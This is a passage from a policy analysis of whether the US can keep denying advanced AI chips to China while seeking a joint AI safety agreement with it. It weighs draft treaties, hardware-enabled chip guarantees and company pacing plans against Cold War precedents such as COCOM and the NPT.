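| Occasion | Result on AI | What it commits the governments to |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First government talks | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Shared statement on human control of nuclear weapons | A political principle, with no inspection |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Further talks and a means of contact, with no published rules for alerts |
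| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Unclear, since there is no joint text |

The results in the table do not limit which models either country may train or which chips it may use, and they place no obligations on other countries. On the Cold War timeline, they are closer to the exchanges of the early 1960s than to the NPT. The trade truce is firmer than any of them because both governments made concessions and each can see whether the other is complying. But it is temporary and concerns the embargo more than AI safety.

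The week of the Shenzhen meeting is the best evidence so far that chip denial and diplomacy can continue together. The United States filed its new rule on Monday, and Chinese ministries denounced it on Tuesday. Xi met Trump at the airport on Wednesday. On Thursday, the day the rule took effect, Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI safety. But Xi had strong reasons not to cancel the meeting, since he was hosting a regional summit and wanted to preserve the trade truce, and his general call for safety required almost no sacrifice. China has yet to accept a burdensome limit on its own AI, or put pressure on a friendly country, while the United States withholds chips that China wants.

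## What proposed AI agreements would require of China and of chip controls

Researchers and the heads of AI companies have proposed arrangements that go well beyond anything Washington and Beijing have agreed to in their talks since 2024. Some would end the chip embargo when China joined, some would let China buy chips if it met certain conditions, and at least one would keep the embargo.

### The work of a co-guarantor

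A co-guarantor of an AI agreement would have five tasks. On nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union took on some of them and did not have to do the rest.

| Task | Soviet Union and nuclear weapons | China and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Drafted the NPT with the United States and helped write the suppliers' guidelines | Agree on limits, definitions and lists of controlled chips |
| Limits at home | No cap on its arsenal under the NPT | Cap the training or the capability of Chinese models |
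| Verification | No compulsory inspections | Admit inspectors to data centres and perhaps to laboratories |
| Exporters | Required safeguards on nuclear exports | Control sales of Chinese chips and perhaps the release of model weights |
| Third states | Pressed South Africa and North Korea but largely spared India | Press friendly countries that build large data centres |

Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an effective agreement would have to restrain the two countries sponsoring it. China's main obligations would therefore be domestic limits and verification, the areas in which the NPT required least of the Soviet Union. Controlling exports could also be harder, because companies such as DeepSeek publish their model weights, and no government can recall weights that others have already copied.

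### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the most demanding of these designs, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They acknowledge that neither government yet has the political will for such an agreement.

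The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the agreement day to day. China would therefore have as much say over the rules as the United States.

The main limit is on the computation used for training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. The parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from starting a run in its own building.

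To enforce this, the parties would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into facilities declared to the technical body. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly as fast as the H200. Scher and colleagues chose the number by working out how long a group that size would take to reach the training limits. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 16 of them working at half their maximum speed would manage

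16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

The undeclared chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who had them could therefore train a small model, but training a banned one would be impractical.

The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power is much looser, with a threshold about 47 times as high. On the same assumptions, a Chinese customer renting just under that amount could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The draft would therefore ban everyone, including Americans, from doing training that the US government currently lets Chinese companies do abroad without a licence.

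### Who could buy chips

Article VI of the draft deals with exports. It separates chips from the machines that make them:

| Goods | Sales between parties | Sales to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved, with tracking | Presumed denied |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Require the Executive Council's consensus | Presumed denied |
| Other advanced chips and their equipment | Unrestricted by this article | Require the technical body's authorisation |

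Scher and colleagues cite COCOM as a precedent for this kind of embargo, along with the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the current American chip controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closer match, because the main rivals would both be members and jointly withhold goods from others. The equipment rule resembles COCOM's, except that China would hold one of the vetoes.

They treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips because it lasts longer. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a country could join, use imported machines to build up a chip industry, and then leave. A party that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. As Scher and colleagues recognise, North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT shows how hard this requirement could be to enforce.

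Joining would end the denial of chips to China, but not necessarily the denial of chipmaking equipment. The United States could keep vetoing sales of advanced machines to Chinese factories, and China could veto sales to American ones, such as a Dutch company's sale to a factory in Arizona. The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and better ways to make them. Together these rules could preserve the chipmaking lead of the United States and its allies, though Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI itself.

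Chinese companies would also be able to do less with the new chips than they could today. They could run existing models and train small ones, but not train a more advanced general-purpose model. That restriction would make the sales tolerable for Washington, since inspectors would prevent much of what the embargo prevents now.

### What inspectors would see

Each party would accept continuous monitoring of its declared data centres. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive arrangements.

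A surprise inspection of a suspected secret site would need the Council's consensus, so either government could block an inspection of itself. Both would still receive everything the technical body learned and keep using their own satellites and spies. The draft also permits "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against a country that appears to be building superintelligence. Governments would have to try measures such as sanctions first if there was time. If China vetoed an inspection that Washington considered vital, Washington could have to choose between trusting China and attacking it, which is a serious weakness in a treaty between nuclear powers.

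Monitoring chips would also miss a lot of research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Since better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware, a ban on large training runs would gradually lose its effect unless governments restricted research too.

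Scher lists 28 ways to check such a restriction. They include interviews with scientists, international search warrants, monitoring software on employees' computers and full-time auditors inside AI companies. Another is to have an AI system read a company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the system. Research would become still harder to police if AI systems did most of it, because they are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers.

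The draft treaty provides for American and Chinese auditors in some high-risk organisations, and for parties to offer asylum to people who report violations. The Soviet Union let the IAEA inspect some civilian reactors in the 1980s, but the NPT never placed American officials in Soviet weapons laboratories or encouraged Soviet scientists to report violations there.

The United States and China would also have to restrain everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. They expect the two countries to get most other states to join through pressure, promised access to chips and, where necessary, sanctions.

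### Chips in return for safeguards

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes turning the American export controls into a treaty, the "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Those countries would have to regulate their leading AI companies, track their chips and let the agency check that they were doing so.

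Belfield would build the system in four phases. Exporters would first set up a chip registry, which could work with reports from as few as six companies. They would then add random audits to catch smuggling, and later require security features in the chips. They would withhold chips from countries that stayed outside the agency only in the last phase.

This plan could work without China's help as a supplier. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so exporters would keep their leverage, whereas Canada had little over India once it had supplied a reactor.

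The supply chain may not stay so concentrated. In 2024, Belfield thought China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips. But in 2025, Scher and colleagues described an emerging Chinese supply chain that already produced some notable chips. If China began exporting AI chips without safeguards, it could undercut the agreement, as France might have undercut the Zangger Committee.

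Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies but without China, because of general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of Chinese spying. If he is right, the chip controls would help keep China out of the agency that could end them.

China would thus begin as a target. It could later regain access to chips by adopting the safeguards, which Belfield considers an improvement on an embargo that offers no way out. But it would join on terms that others had written. Its position would be closer to that of a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, which accepts inspections to import reactors, than to the Soviet Union's.

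The embargo reflects an American worry that China would use AI to strengthen its armed forces. Safeguards could show that China was developing AI carefully, but they would not remove the worry that it would put well-tested AI to military use. Kissinger made a similar point about the Kaliningrad reactor when he told Ford that IAEA inspections would not protect the technology. A certificate from the agency might therefore not persuade Washington to sell.

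### Turning refusal into conditional sale

Better hardware might give Washington more options than selling a chip freely or refusing to sell it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small "guarantee processor" that manufacturers would seal in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip. It could produce trustworthy records of how the owner had used the chip, or it could block certain uses. An exporter could use it to attach several conditions to a sale:

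- **Location.** A computer at a known site sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.
- **Expiry.** The chip works only while it receives regular licences from the exporter or another trusted body. If it goes missing, the licences stop.
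- **Type of work.** The chip refuses large training runs without special permission, or runs only approved models. Slower connections between chips would have a similar effect, because training currently needs much faster ones than running a finished model.

COCOM members had to rely on a Soviet buyer's letter promising civilian use. An exporter could use these features to check parts of such a promise and enforce some of them.

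The processor could not check the buyer's purpose. A model that finds flaws in software is equally useful to someone repairing a computer system and someone attacking it. Aarne and Petrie do not expect a processor to tell the two apart. Records alone would not stop a violation either, so the exporter would still have to punish the buyer, perhaps by refusing further sales.

The bigger difficulty is trust. If Washington could stop renewing the licences, it could shut down Chinese data centres during an unrelated dispute. China might also suspect hidden weaknesses in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries could design the processor together, or that each could make its own and have the chip work only when the two processors agreed. In their illustration,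 the second approach might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

Washington could put such devices on exported chips without China's trust, but it would need that trust if the two countries wanted to use the same devices to check each other's data centres. Washington could therefore use the devices to make chip denial conditional without making China a co-guarantor.

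The devices would also have to survive determined attempts to tamper with them. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in every thousand. If someone had compromised n devices, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

That is 63 per cent for a batch of 1,000 devices but only about 10 per cent for a batch of 100. Testing would therefore be good at exposing the large-scale tampering needed for a secret training run, but poor at preventing the theft of a model's weights, for which a single compromised device might be enough.

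None of this helps with the many chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study by Aarne and others, estimated in late 2025 that reliable devices would take another two to five years to develop. Governments would then have to wait for new chips or refit the old ones, which Scher and colleagues think could take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Scher and colleagues believe inspectors would have to visit in person until then.

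### The companies' plans for pacing AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also urged the US government to tighten the embargo by blocking sales to China of powerful chips and the machines that make them. He wanted action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, and Washington restricted that use two months later. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay.

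The two requests fit together because American companies can slow down with less risk of being overtaken if Chinese companies are short of chips. The embargo would thus provide some of the protection that Chinese consent provides in the draft treaty.

Anthropic argued for denying China chips before it called for a slowdown. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). That comparison puts China in the position of a target of nonproliferation policy, rather than in the Soviet Union's Cold War role as one of its sponsors.

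*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. The principles include outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A country can adopt such rules on its own, without China's agreement.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own plan on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two want AI companies to agree on a series of limits and to require adequate safeguards before moving up to each new one. They suggest defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they accept that countries have a growing stake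 in developing the most capable systems.

A limit on capability would apply to the finished model, however many chips its developer used. It would not require or forbid chip sales to China. Chinese companies could in principle accept the same limit while the embargo continued, much as the Soviet Union accepted the NPT. But someone would have to test their most advanced models, including any secret ones, and governments would probably have to arrange the tests. Without Chinese participation, the limit would restrain only the companies that signed up.

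### China's proposals

China's proposals emphasise equal access. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It supports discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also calls for testing AI systems according to their risk, keeping AI under human control and cooperating against its misuse by terrorists and criminals. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

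These proposals and Li Qiang's plan for a world AI organisation would give China a large part in writing the rules, but they are much less specific about what else China would have to do. The initiative sets no limit on training and provides for no inspectors, so it would be hard to tell whether any country, including China, was complying.

China's proposals would also end chip denial, since the initiative opposes disrupting supply chains for political ends. Equal rights, applied literally, would rule out the American embargo and conflict with Scher and colleagues' plan to deny chips to outsiders. The proposals contain nothing comparable to the NPT's exchange of safeguards for access to peaceful technology. China itself requires export licences for rare earths, which suggests that it objects less to export controls in general than to those aimed at it.

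### Partner, target or both

| Proposal | China's role | Chip denial |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, full agreement | Partner | Ends for chips; equipment sales need American and Chinese consent |
| Scher and colleagues, early stages | Both | Continues |
| Belfield | Target at first, possibly a partner later | Becomes conditional on safeguards |
| Aarne and Petrie | Target if Washington alone sets the conditions; partner if both countries trust the device | Becomes conditional on how buyers use the chips |
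| Amodei | Target | Continues |
| Altman and Brockman | Partner if Chinese companies accept the limits | Unaffected by the limits themselves |
| Chinese proposals | Partner, formally equal to every other state | Ends |

The early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan come closest to the Cold War arrangement. One possible route to their treaty begins with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure channels, warn each other of large training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. They would next negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The treaty's rules on chip sales would take effect only after that. Scher and colleagues recommend keeping the advanced chip supply chain in a small group of countries until then.

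During those years China would be helping to build the agreement while the United States withheld its best chips, and the two policies could interfere with each other. The annual reports would cover the location and capacity of data centres and the hardware in use, so an honest Chinese report could reveal smuggled chips and show Washington the gaps in its embargo. Moscow did not face this problem because the NPT never required it to disclose the Western computers and machine tools it had obtained in spite of COCOM. Negotiators could try to solve the problem by promising not to use the reports to enforce export controls, or by allowing China to keep any chips it declared. Either promise would weaken the embargo before the treaty was in force.

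## Whether the Cold War precedent applies to AI chips

Someone who wants to keep denying chips to China while seeking an AI agreement with it can cite the Cold War in support. The argument has three premises:

1. The United States and its allies withheld strategic technology from the Soviet Union while Washington and Moscow jointly upheld the NPT.
2. The embargo did not keep the Soviet Union out of the treaty or seriously damage its cooperation.
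3. The Soviet Union tolerated the embargo for reasons that would also hold for China, chips and an AI agreement.

The conclusion is that the United States could go on denying China advanced chips while China acted as co-guarantor.

Premise 1 is true, and the comparison is closer because both embargoes were partial. COCOM approved most requests for exceptions in the 1970s, and Washington licenses sales of the H200 to China today. Premise 2 is fairly well supported for the Soviet Union, although some damage could be missing from the record, which is mostly American.

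But one country is a very small sample. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, make a similar point about their own study of nuclear diplomacy in the 1940s. A single shock could have changed the outcome of that diplomacy, so they recommend also studying why people decided as they did. Two refusals are worth examining this way. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for nuclear control in 1946, and China denounced the NPT in 1968. Both were well behind the United States in nuclear technology at the time.

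### Why Moscow refused in 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. That March, American officials and scientists finished the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a plan for international control of atomic energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He appointed Bernard Baruch, who had advised Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt, to defend American interests at the United Nations.

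Baruch made the plan tougher. When he presented it on 14 June, he promised "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would destroy its bombs only after an international authority could ensure that no other country could build one, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban nuclear weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards, with the Soviet Union keeping its veto, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history.

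The order mattered because Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet nuclear resources, without an equivalent American disclosure at that stage. Washington could have learned what it wanted to know and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the United States was asking Moscow "to reveal her only two cards immediately". He meant American ignorance of Soviet research and of Soviet uranium and thorium reserves.

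Before COCOM existed, the United States made a highly secret effort to monopolise the world's high-grade uranium, the main input for a bomb, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to exploit it quickly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years later, in 1949.

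Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, but Stalin would probably have refused even a plan that let him catch up. He had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, quotes Gromyko's judgment forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

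Those files also give reason for caution when a government publicly supports international controls. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that his government appeared to oppose verification altogether. Stalin soon told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. But his bomb programme continued, and he still opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country.

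Zaidi and Dafoe say there were more than enough causes to explain the plan's failure. Besides Stalin's commitment to the bomb, they point to his fear of inspectors, disputes over Eastern Europe, Germany and Iran, and weak support in Washington. They think a balanced bargain would have been easier to find if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. Soviet inferiority therefore made agreement harder, but the episode does not show that this inferiority was decisive, let alone that American uranium policy was.

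### China under COCOM

China is a more direct test because COCOM embargoed it. In 1952 the members set up a China Committee, CHINCOM, which withheld more goods from China than COCOM withheld from the Soviet Union. The gap, which officials called the "China differential", widened in 1954, when members shortened the Soviet list but not the Chinese one.

US allies disliked the extra controls on China and increasingly made exceptions to them. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, reported that exceptions for China had grown from $3 million in 1954 to $79 million in 1956, and warned that the issue could divide Washington from Britain, France and Japan. On 30 May 1957, the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). COCOM's members lifted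 the extra controls that year, but the United States kept its total embargo on China until 1971.

The differential probably cost China little by then. According to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957), ending it would save China about $35 million a year, less than a tenth of the value of its recorded imports from non-communist countries. Most of the saving would come from cheaper shipping and no longer paying extra for goods it bought secretly. China could already get many controlled goods through other countries.

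The 1968 NPT offered China a privileged position. *The Nuclear Club* points out that China was one of five countries entitled to the status of nuclear-weapon state. China's leaders still objected to the treaty. On 21 June, ten days before it opened for signature, Peking Review (1968), an English-language Chinese weekly, carried a People's Daily commentary titled "Nuclear Fraud Jointly Hatched by the United States and the Soviet Union".

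The COCOM embargo is a poor explanation for China's hostility to the NPT. Members had stopped applying stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union eleven years earlier, yet Moscow was sponsoring the treaty while Beijing denounced it. The much stricter American embargo may have contributed, but China had larger reasons to object. In the mid-1960s it regarded both superpowers as its major enemies, according to *Impacts of China's Nuclear Doctrine on International* (2021). *China's Nuclear Policy and International Order in the 21st Century* notes that China had called since 1963 for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. The NPT left the superpowers' arsenals intact, and China, unlike the Soviet Union, had not helped to write it.

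*Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes how COCOM's members tightened their controls on China again in 1968–69 to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. They stopped licensing 42 items for China while making the same items easier to license for the Soviet Union. At a COCOM meeting in October 1968, the American delegation argued that computers could improve the yield of nuclear warheads and the accuracy of missiles, so nobody should export any to China.

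This is the closest Cold War parallel to chip denial, because the United States was trying to withhold computers from a rival to slow a weapons programme. But the new differential cannot explain the commentary of June 1968, which came first. Easing the controls did not quickly change China's position either. Members abolished CHINCOM in 1972, and by March 1975 computers were the only one of the 42 items still subject to the differential. China did not join the NPT until 1992, while COCOM still existed. By then China had been opening its economy for more than a decade and had gradually come to support nonproliferation.

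China's attitude to the treaty followed its wider foreign policy more closely than it followed the embargo. This gives Premise 2 some support beyond the Soviet case, but it also suggests that relaxing an embargo may not be enough to win a rival's cooperation.

### What Moscow already had

Premise 3 is much harder to defend. COCOM did not stop the Soviet Union from having the weapons that the NPT regulated. Western computers would have helped Soviet missile designers, but the Soviet Union did not need Western computers to be a nuclear power or to uphold the treaty.

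Chips are the main input to the capability that an AI agreement would regulate. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty relies mainly on monitoring chips, attribute AI progress to large-scale use of specialised chips and to better algorithms. When Washington withholds chips, it holds back the same capability it would ask China to limit.

The contrast is only partial, because Chinese companies have trained advanced models despite the controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with 5 × 10²⁴ for the American model gpt-oss-120B. China already has much of the capability, and denying it chips affects how much more it can get.

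Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country has enough protected weapons to retaliate after any attack (a secure second-strike capability). They see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value would level off. Chinese leaders have no clear way of knowing when they have enough AI, whereas Soviet leaders could decide that they had enough missiles and accept worse computers.

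### Limits that preserve a lead

The NPT did not limit Soviet forces, which were approaching parity with American ones when the treaty opened for signature. An AI agreement could keep China permanently behind the United States, depending on what it limited.

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had 10 million advanced chips and China had 2 million. A freeze on the number of chips would preserve a five-to-one American advantage. An equal ceiling on training would look fairer and could end the American lead in model quality, but Americans could still run about five times as many copies of a given model. China would probably want a way to close the chip gap in return for accepting either limit, which the embargo is meant to prevent.

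### Inspecting the sponsors

Unlike the NPT, an AI agreement that limited American and Chinese developers would have to send compulsory inspectors to its own sponsors.

Coe and Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is difficult because inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see could also help an enemy in a war. In their game-theoretic model, no deal is possible if this trade-off is too severe for either side. The model also implies that a government with no arms programme to hide may still keep inspectors out to avoid exposing its other forces.

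As early as 1951, the CIA wrote that forcing full Soviet disclosure and minimising the risk to the United States were "largely contradictory" objectives. A 1963 paper for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that Soviet leaders mainly feared that inspectors would identify targets for a nuclear strike. But the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where its important military secrets were not at risk, so it evidently did not object to inspection in itself.

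Data centres are more like Soviet missile bases than Antarctic research stations, because they can hold military plans and valuable commercial secrets. China would have another reason to keep inspectors out while the embargo lasted, since they might find smuggled chips.

Part of this difficulty would exist even if the United States sold China every chip it wanted, because a limit on both countries' most advanced AI would have no clear precedent. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The NPT let its sponsors go on developing nuclear weapons, so it is not an exception.

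### Retaliation

The Soviet Union could do little economic harm to COCOM's members, but China tried to pressure them even in the 1950s. According to the CIA, China withheld coal and iron ore from Japan to make Tokyo drop the CHINCOM controls. China also paid higher prices for rubber from countries that did not apply those controls, to pressure those that did.

China's control of rare earths gives it much stronger leverage, as Washington discovered before the 2025 trade truce. American allies are also exposed, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that they worry Chinese retaliation and broader controls could harm their companies.

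Chinese retaliation would not necessarily damage an AI agreement. China could restrict mineral exports while its inspectors kept working in American data centres, and this would most likely weaken the embargo instead. But an agreement would also give China another way to retaliate, because in a dispute over chips it could threaten to suspend inspections. That would alarm Washington more than a Soviet threat to miss a suppliers' meeting in London would have.

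### A toy model

Not all of these differences count against denying chips. An embargo could make China more willing to join an agreement by worsening its prospects outside one. A toy model with invented numbers shows how the effect could be positive or negative.

Let V be the value of leading in AI, and let q be China's chance of winning that prize if it stays outside the agreement. Inside the agreement, China can expect a share a of the same prize. T is the harm that the agreement avoids, such as a serious accident or an attack by a third state. China can expect qV − T outside and aV inside. It joins if aV is greater than qV − T, which is the same as

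(q − a)V < T.

The left side is what China gives up by joining, and the right side is what it gains in safety. With V = 100 and T = 20, the results are:

| Case | q | a | (q − a)V | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chip denial | 0.50 | 0.20 | 30 | Refuses |
| Denial hurts China only outside the agreement | 0.35 | 0.20 | 15 | Joins |
| Denial also hurts China inside the agreement | 0.35 | 0.05 | 30 | Refuses |

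Denial can lower both q and a. It makes joining more attractive to China if q falls more than a does, and less attractive if a falls more. In the last row, both fall by 0.15, so China faces the same sacrifice as without denial. With q at 0.35, China joins only if a stays above 0.15.

How far *a* falls depends on the agreement. If members could buy chips freely, denial would hurt only countries that stayed outside. If the embargo continued after China joined, its share would probably fall, although a strict ceiling on training would limit the loss by making extra chips less useful. The arrangement most like COCOM, in which the United States keeps embargoing a full partner, is therefore the most likely to produce the refusal in the last row. The embargo probably had little effect on either number for the Soviet Union, because Moscow could produce its own nuclear weapons whether or not it joined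 the NPT.

### Replies to the objections

One reply is that fear of accidents and third states could outweigh China's losses. If T rose above 30, China would join in all three cases. The Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging, because American and Soviet officials viewed third-state nuclear programmes similarly and, as Potter and Bidgood wrote for War on the Rocks, often turned to each other for support.

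That shared fear had limits, though. In *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, on American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being". Fear of AI may also be harder to share. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the world had seen atomic bombs destroy cities before governments tried to control them, whereas the risks of AI accidents are subtler and depend more on theory. But writing in 2021, before the chip controls, they also judged that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1940s, and that their interests conflict less completely.

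Chinese progress in chipmaking could weaken the main objection. If China could produce enough of its own advanced chips, an American embargo would threaten it less, and its position would be closer to the Soviet Union's. But progress would improve China's prospects outside an agreement as well as inside one. If it only cancelled the effects of denial, q and a would return to 0.5 and 0.2, and China would refuse. If it also made China an equal partner, with a at 0.4, the sacrifice would be only 10 and China would join. This second case resembles 1968, when the Soviet Union was approaching parity, more than 1946. But it does little to justify chip denial, because China would be joining after denial had failed.

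A more promising reply is to make access conditional, as in Belfield's plan to sell chips to countries that accept safeguards. If q were 0.35 and access raised a to 0.3, China would give up only 5 by joining. This is a good argument for having chip controls, but it is incompatible with the conclusion that the precedent was supposed to support, because denial would end when China became a partner.

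The same is true of using the controls to bargain, since Washington would have to give up at least some of them. American policy towards China offers a precedent. Gong describes how President Nixon eased trade restrictions from 1969, before his visit to Beijing in 1972, to signal that he wanted better relations. The China differential of the 1950s is a less encouraging example. Washington blocked changes for years and offered a compromise only in May 1957, a few weeks before Britain abandoned the stricter list to help its exporters. China did not have to make a nuclear concession in return.

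Chip controls could similarly lose their bargaining value if allies stopped enforcing them, or if China learned to do without foreign chips. Beijing would also have to trust Washington to keep its side of a bargain, which is harder when American rules change as often as they have since 2022.

### What the model omits

The toy model assumes that China keeps its promises once it joins. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for cheating. In its simplest version, one state tries to stop another from arming. A deal without intrusive inspections is possible if

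δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is the total benefit of the deal to both states, and G is what the second state would gain from having the new weapons. λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a failed attempt. k is the cost of an attempt, and δ measures how much the states value the future. The left side is what a state risks losing by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

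Chip denial could lower λ, because a secret AI project would be less likely to succeed without advanced chips. When λ is very small, the temptation to cheat almost disappears, and imperfect monitoring may be enough to sustain a deal. The toy model doesn't include this advantage of denial. Selling China chips as a reward for joining the deal could reduce the advantage, unless inspectors or devices in the chips could reveal how China was using them.

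The toy model also limits China to joining or refusing, whereas real governments can cooperate selectively. The Soviet Union pressed South Africa but largely spared India. China might share warnings of accidents with Washington and still refuse inspections. The model leaves out the cost of inspections, economic retaliation and resentment at unequal terms. It also holds T constant, although an embargo could change T, for instance by leading Chinese developers to cut back on safety work to catch up.

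The United States also has to want an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in 1946 many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to compromise. If denying China chips left it far enough behind to want an agreement, Washington could become less willing to offer one.
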